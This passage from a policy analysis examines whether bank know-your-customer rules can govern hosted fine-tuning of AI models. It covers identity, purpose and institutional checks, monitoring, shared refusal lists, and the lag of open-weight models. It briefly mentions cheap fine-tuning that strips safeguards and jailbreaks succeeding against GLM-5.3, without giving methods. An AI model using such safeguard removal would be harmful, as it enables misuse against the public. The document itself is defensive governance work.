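*Structured access* (2022) made an early case for controlling how people access a model as well as what the model can do. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) added that a developer who hosts a model can check customers, monitor them and withdraw their access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed withdrawing access from anyone who tries to get around the safeguards.

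Egan and Heim's proposal follows bank rules most closely. Cloud companies would verify the identity and beneficial owners of any customer whose computing passed a threshold, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold would initially be about the amount of computing used for models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The companies could measure usage from billing records, which protects privacy because they wouldn't see the customer's code or data. However, the threshold would leave out nearly all fine-tuning, including Qi and colleagues' 20-cent attack.

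Shah and colleagues propose access rules that combine practices from banks and laboratories. A customer would submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit risky experiments to a review board. The developer would check the customer's identity document and past requests, and search for the customer's name in terrorist lists and news reports. For fine-tuning, the customer might have to give the training data to the developer's team, which would train and test the model before handing it over.

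They also suggest keeping two versions of a model, one with a dangerous capability and one without it, and reserving the more capable version for approved customers. This would suit fine-tuning well, because a customer gains little by removing the refusals from a model with almost no knowledge of pathogens. But the weaker version is hard to make. Researchers disagree about whether current "unlearning" methods delete knowledge from a model's weights, and further training might restore knowledge that a method only hid.

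Two proposals from 2026 cover AI tools for biology, such as models that design proteins. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI, sorts these tools into four levels of risk. Tools at the lowest level are open to anyone. At the second level, people who want the whole model, including its weights, must show an institutional e-mail address or similar evidence of affiliation. The third level adds a stricter identity check, such as a video call or a government document, and requires evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community. At the highest level, the host also verifies a specific project, perhaps by looking at the grant or calling a colleague.

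Carter and Butchello allow customers who only use a tool through the host's service to go through the checks for one level lower, because a host can oversee what its users do.

Hosted fine-tuning falls between using a model and owning it. The customer never receives the weights but may still be able to remove the safeguards, which is part of what makes a released model dangerous. Carter and Butchello recommend guardrails and monitoring for hosts that allow fine-tuning. A cautious host could go further and withhold the discount until it has tested the tuned model.

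*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that researchers apply for access through their university, hospital or company. The institution would confirm who they are and what they plan to do, and the model's host would keep a list of institutions it trusts. Software would screen the designs the model produced, and the host would look for activity that didn't fit the researcher's stated purpose. A person would review the evidence before the host cut off anyone's access.

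### How good is the banking precedent?

Feldman and colleagues describe their scheme as an adaptation of "a proven model" from finance. Banks have shown that gatekeepers can check enormous numbers of customers without stopping business. Feldman and colleagues point to the volume of payments that modern systems handle despite the checks, which is good evidence that most honest customers can tolerate them. Banks have, however, dropped some customers, such as money transmitters. For the further claim that monitoring and reporting help to disrupt illicit finance, Feldman and colleagues cite guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, which writes the standards.

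Independent evidence is less favorable to KYC. Seizure rates are low, Nazzari and Reuter found no sign that laundering has become harder, and banks' first replies to new customers hardly varied with risk. The checks may still deter some crime, and banks' reports do help investigators. The banking record therefore supports using KYC to trace people afterward much more strongly than using it to block them beforehand.

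Feldman and colleagues also argue that finance has found ways to detect well-resourced actors behind complex ownership structures. It has, but banks often don't use them. TD Bank let one man launder money through other people's accounts for about three years, although its tellers had recognized what he was doing.

A fine-tuning provider may have fewer chances than a bank to notice misuse. A launderer must move money repeatedly, while someone who wants a model without safeguards may need only one training job. But the provider can examine the training file and test the finished model, whereas a bank can't tell where money came from by examining the money itself.

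### Names, owners and lists

An identity check is the easiest feature to copy. It costs a bank about $15 per new account, and OpenAI already runs one for some products. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes full KYC from the more basic practice of linking each request to an account. Verifying customers' names makes bans harder to escape, because a banned customer needs somebody else's documents to come back. Investigators also know whom to look for if the model causes harm.

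Checking a customer's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do. Someone planning a first offense has a genuine passport and a clean record, and an organized group can pay other people to sign up on its behalf. Developers should still verify identity before they let anyone fine-tune a capable model, but they should expect this to help with bans and investigations rather than with identifying dangerous customers.

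The case for asking about beneficial owners is weaker. Egan and Heim expect companies to have the information on hand, since their banks ask for it too. Some rules also can't work without it, such as Anthropic's ban on subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But banks ask because an owner can use a company to hide money, while a fine-tuned model may be most useful to an employee who owns no shares. Public universities and many hospitals have no owners in this sense. A developer would also struggle to verify the answers, since American companies no longer have to report their owners to the government.

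Developers should therefore ask about ownership when a company wants a restricted model or when a rule depends on who owns the customer. For a new company with no track record, asking where its money comes from may be more useful. Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a warning sign, and a customer can't explain its funding just by naming a relative as the owner.

Government lists are easy to use. Feldman and colleagues would exclude anyone on the main sanctions, terrorism and export lists, and people convicted under biological weapons laws. A host that relies on lists doesn't have to judge who seems trustworthy. But lists contain only people and companies that a government has already identified, under names it already knows. Cadence's Chinese customer got around the Entity List with an alias. There is also no public list of people who have misused AI. Any scheme should include list checks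 because they take so little effort, even if they rarely stop anyone.

### Is the purpose legitimate?

A DNA manufacturer can check whether a laboratory studies the organism whose genes it has ordered. Most fine-tuning jobs involve nothing so specific to check. If a hospital wants discharge notes in its own format, or a shop wants a model that answers questions about refunds, no one's approval would make the purpose more credible. Requiring proof of legitimacy from every customer would therefore mostly create paperwork.

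The full check makes sense for jobs on dangerous subjects, such as virology or finding flaws in software, and for models with dangerous capabilities. For biology, providers could use Carter and Butchello's four levels. For other jobs, a short statement of purpose should be enough, because the provider can compare it with the training file.

Feldman and colleagues give an example of such a comparison. A scientist working on influenza vaccines may well produce designs that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer could confirm this and let the work continue. The same designs would be suspicious if they came from someone who had claimed to be analyzing mitochondrial genomes. A bank can't make this kind of comparison until it sees payments, but a fine-tuning provider can make it before training starts.

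Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks are often biased toward people at established, well-funded institutions and against those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One expert they interviewed wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. That is fairer, but there can be many decisions to make.

### Illustration: screening 50,000 applicants

Suppose 50,000 customers apply to fine-tune a model and ten are malicious. The scale is plausible, since customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models on OpenAI's service, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026). Suppose also that the first screen flags 90 percent of malicious applicants and 1 percent of honest ones.

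- Malicious applicants flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Honest applicants flagged: 49,990 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- Total flagged: about 509

Only 1.8 percent of the flagged applicants are malicious, so a provider that refused them all would turn away 500 honest customers to stop nine malicious ones. If staff instead spent two hours on each case at $60 an hour, the reviews would cost about $61,000, or $1.22 per application. That is affordable, but the result then depends on the reviewers' judgment. If three of the nine convince them with a cover story, four of the ten malicious applicants get through, including the one that the screen missed.

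A 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic, since few DNA suppliers refused the disguised orders from MIT. If the screen flagged only 10 percent of malicious applicants, the reviewers would be looking for one malicious applicant among 501 flagged applicants.

### Letting institutions vouch

A university knows its researchers far better than an AI developer can, because it has hired and trained them and, in many cases, reviewed their experiments. Feldman and colleagues would use that knowledge and hold the institution accountable for it by letting a host stop accepting any institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people. An institution could also sponsor an independent researcher, and the host would learn something from a refusal.

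The main precedent Feldman and colleagues use is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in American laboratories. Federal law determines which agents the program covers and who may not handle them. Each institution registers, names a responsible official and decides who gets access. The Justice Department also runs a security risk assessment on those people. A voluntary scheme run by AI companies would lack that second check, which matters most if an institution is careless or is itself a front. Feldman and colleagues suggest federal vetting for the riskiest models, but they acknowledge that it would be the hardest part to set up.

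The threat to drop an institution may also be less effective than it sounds. If one doctoral student at a university with 5,000 users misused a model, the host would have to cut off thousands of innocent people or back down. Vouching also does little about insiders, because a researcher with a real job and bad intentions would still be vouched for.

Vouching works best in fields where institutions already supervise the work, including much of biology. It works poorly for ordinary commercial fine-tuning because many small companies have nobody to vouch for them. Even in biology, hosts would need another way for people outside established institutions to get access.

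### A hosted model can be switched off

Exporters lose control of a machine once it ships, and a buyer may deceive officials who inspect it later, as the Super Micro allegations illustrate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifying the location of AI chips after sale. That would show where a chip was but not what it was computing, and nobody could take the chip back remotely.

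A company that hosts a fine-tuned model can cut off a customer it should not have approved, which makes lenient initial checks less risky. A provider might accept a new customer after a simple check, limit how much they can use the model, and gradually relax the limit if their use keeps matching their stated purpose.

A provider can also make approval temporary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which studies outside experts who test AI models, lists access that persists too long among seven security risks. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Providers could limit customers' access in the same way. If a hospital had to renew its approval every year, the provider would learn whether the project had ended or the hospital had changed owners.

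Shah and colleagues borrow several warning signs from banks, including a sudden rise in use, a change in the account's ownership and connections from sanctioned countries. A fine-tuning provider can also examine the training file and the tuned model's behavior, so it has more evidence than a bank has.

But switching off a model doesn't take back the answers it has already given. Someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon still has them, and a company that has collected a million answers to train its own model can still use them. Control over the model is therefore most valuable against misuse that takes time, such as a long series of frauds. If a customer needs only one good answer to do harm, the provider has to act before it releases the model.

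Monitoring also depends on records, and AI companies keep them for much less time than banks do. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. If police ask about a customer six months later, the provider may have nothing to show them. A provider could keep the training file and test results longer than everyday requests, which would preserve the most useful evidence with less harm to privacy.

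With those changes, continuing monitoring could work better for fine-tuning than it does for banks. A host doesn't need inspections after delivery, because it can test the model whenever it likes. If a customer has downloaded the weights, an inspector could never be sure of having found every copy. Carter and Butchello would instead use licenses that forbid customers to pass on high-risk models. A license gives the developer grounds to sue, but it won't stop someone who planned to break it. They also suggest letting approved users work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents downloads, which is close to hosting.

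### Reporting suspicious customers

If a provider refuses a dangerous customer without telling anyone, that person can try another provider. AI developers can already report a crime to the police, but unlike banks, they lack a clear duty to report, a standard for what to report, and a government office with the technical staff to understand a suspicious training file.

Developers that feared being punished for failing to report customers might report too many, as some banks do, and every unnecessary report could expose a customer's private data. Egan and Heim would limit this by having the government define the profiles that cloud companies must report. A similar rule for fine-tuning might cover customers who submit false documents or repeatedly upload data meant to remove safeguards, but not those whose files merely look odd.

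Protected reporting is worth copying because its value to investigators is the best-supported benefit of the banking rules. Copying it would probably take a new law, because its main attraction for developers is protection from lawsuits, which banks already have.

### Illustration: one customer, ten suppliers

Suppose that ten suppliers each refuse a certain malicious customer 90 percent of the time, and that they decide independently. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

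0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a customer who should be refused applies to ten suppliers, and each independently refuses such customers 90 percent of the time, the chance that at least one accepts is about 65 percent. To lower that chance to 10 percent without sharing information, each supplier would have to refuse about 99 percent of the time.

If the first supplier's refusal bound the others, the customer would in effect get only one attempt, with a 10 percent chance of success. This is the advantage of the shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose. They compare the lists to information sharing among banks, but banks have no common register of refusals, so the proposal goes further than what banks do.

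Real suppliers don't decide independently. If they all use the same software, a disguise that fools one will probably fool the rest. Sharing refusals would then make less difference, because there would be fewer to share. A customer could also apply to each supplier under a different name, which is another reason to verify identity first.

Sharing refusals also spreads mistakes, because an honest customer wrongly refused by one supplier can normally go to another, but a shared list would show the refusal to every supplier. If the provider with 50,000 applicants shared every flag, 500 honest people could lose access across the industry. Suppliers should share only refusals that a person has confirmed, and should include the reason and a way to appeal. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, which seems too loose for a list that all hosts must follow.

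American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by an official statement that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend similar guidance for cloud computing. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. With legal protection and an appeals process, shared refusals would fill a gap that all three older regimes leave open.

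### Supervision and penalties

AI developers already promise many of these measures, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Nvidia's framework, which includes limits on fine-tuning and KYC screening for customers with high output needs. The framework scored zero for proof that its containment measures were sufficient.

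A supervisor could ask for that proof, though banking examiners have often settled for complete files. NIST's planned test orders for DNA suppliers are a better model. A supervisor of fine-tuning could apply for access under false names, upload harmful training files, and repeat the test with little effort after each change. It would need staff who understand the technology as well as the developers do. Egan and Heim suggest a new unit in the Commerce Department, with outside experts to reduce the risk that the industry guides its own regulator.

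They also recommend rewarding whistleblowers. The enforcement cases support this, since employees at TD Bank and Cadence had good grounds for suspicion years before the government acted.

Rules without penalties have a poor record. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers adapted by splitting deposits to keep each below $10,000, a practice known as structuring that later became a crime. An AI customer could likewise spread a project over several accounts or providers, so Shah and colleagues want developers to penalize attempts to evade monitoring.

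Heavy fines for every malicious customer a developer fails to catch would do harm. Banks dropped whole classes of honest customers under that kind of pressure, and a developer that earns little from fine-tuning might stop selling it. Penalties should fall on developers that skip the checks, lie about them or ignore what their own staff report, not on those that run the checks properly and still miss a well-disguised customer.

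### What refused customers can use instead

Any check is less useful if refused customers have a good alternative. Criminals who avoid banks can use underground bankers or professional launderers. Digital wallets controlled by AI agents may become another route. *SoK* (2026) points out that anti-money-laundering rules assume a human account holder, so it is unclear who counts as the customer when an agent makes the payments, and a chain of such payments could hide the real owner.

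In DNA synthesis, the alternative to ordering from a company is a benchtop machine. Open-weight models resemble the older benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the new White House policy leaves largely alone. The models are harder to contain, however, because people can copy them at almost no cost.

The quality of the alternative depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier, on a general index. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

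Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months. A refusal therefore delays a capable attacker by between three and ten months, if the closed model is one of the best available.

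Customers can't fine-tune the best available models. GPT-4.1, which they can fine-tune, dates from April 2025, while Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a leading closed model from September 2026. A malicious customer who is refused access to GPT-4.1 can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much better. Vetting customers who want to fine-tune old models therefore does little to protect the public, although it may still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves. Carter and Butchello similarly point out that publishing a model doesn't make it easy to use.

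Vetting is more valuable when a model's dangerous ability is new. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also has strong cyberattack abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic is a competitor of Zhipu, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) likewise found that GLM-5.3 could carry out a serious attack with about $1,000 of computing.

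The restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months, which they used well. Restricting the model that the Commerce Department kept from foreigners in June may have the same effect. Less than six months later, Amazon Ergo, which anyone could download, had the same general score as Claude Fable 5.

Governments could try to keep the most capable biological models from becoming open-weight. Feldman and colleagues suggest using funding conditions or export controls, which may be feasible for a small number of specialized tools. Similar restrictions on general models look unlikely in the United States, where, according to Mozilla, the federal government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

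### Verdict on each feature

| Feature | Does it carry over? | Where it would be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Yes | All customers who fine-tune capable models, mainly to enforce bans and help investigators |
| Beneficial ownership | In part | Companies that want restricted models, and rules that depend on ownership |
| Government lists | Yes | All customers; very cheap, but likely to stop few |
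| Legitimacy checks | In part | Dangerous subjects and capabilities; a short statement of purpose is enough for other jobs |
| Vouching by institutions | In part | Biology and other fields where institutions already supervise the work, with another route for outsiders |
| Continuing monitoring | Yes, possibly better than in banking | Hosted models, if the provider keeps adequate records |
| Reporting with legal protection | Yes, but probably needs a new law | Clear signs of deception or attempts to remove safeguards |
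| Shared refusals | Yes, with legal protection and appeals | Refusals that a person has confirmed |
| Post-delivery checks | No | Hosts can test models directly; inspectors can't find every copy of downloaded weights |
| Supervision | Yes | Undercover tests of results, plus rewards for whistleblowers |
| Penalties | In part | Developers that skip, falsify or ignore checks, but not those that miss a well-disguised customer |
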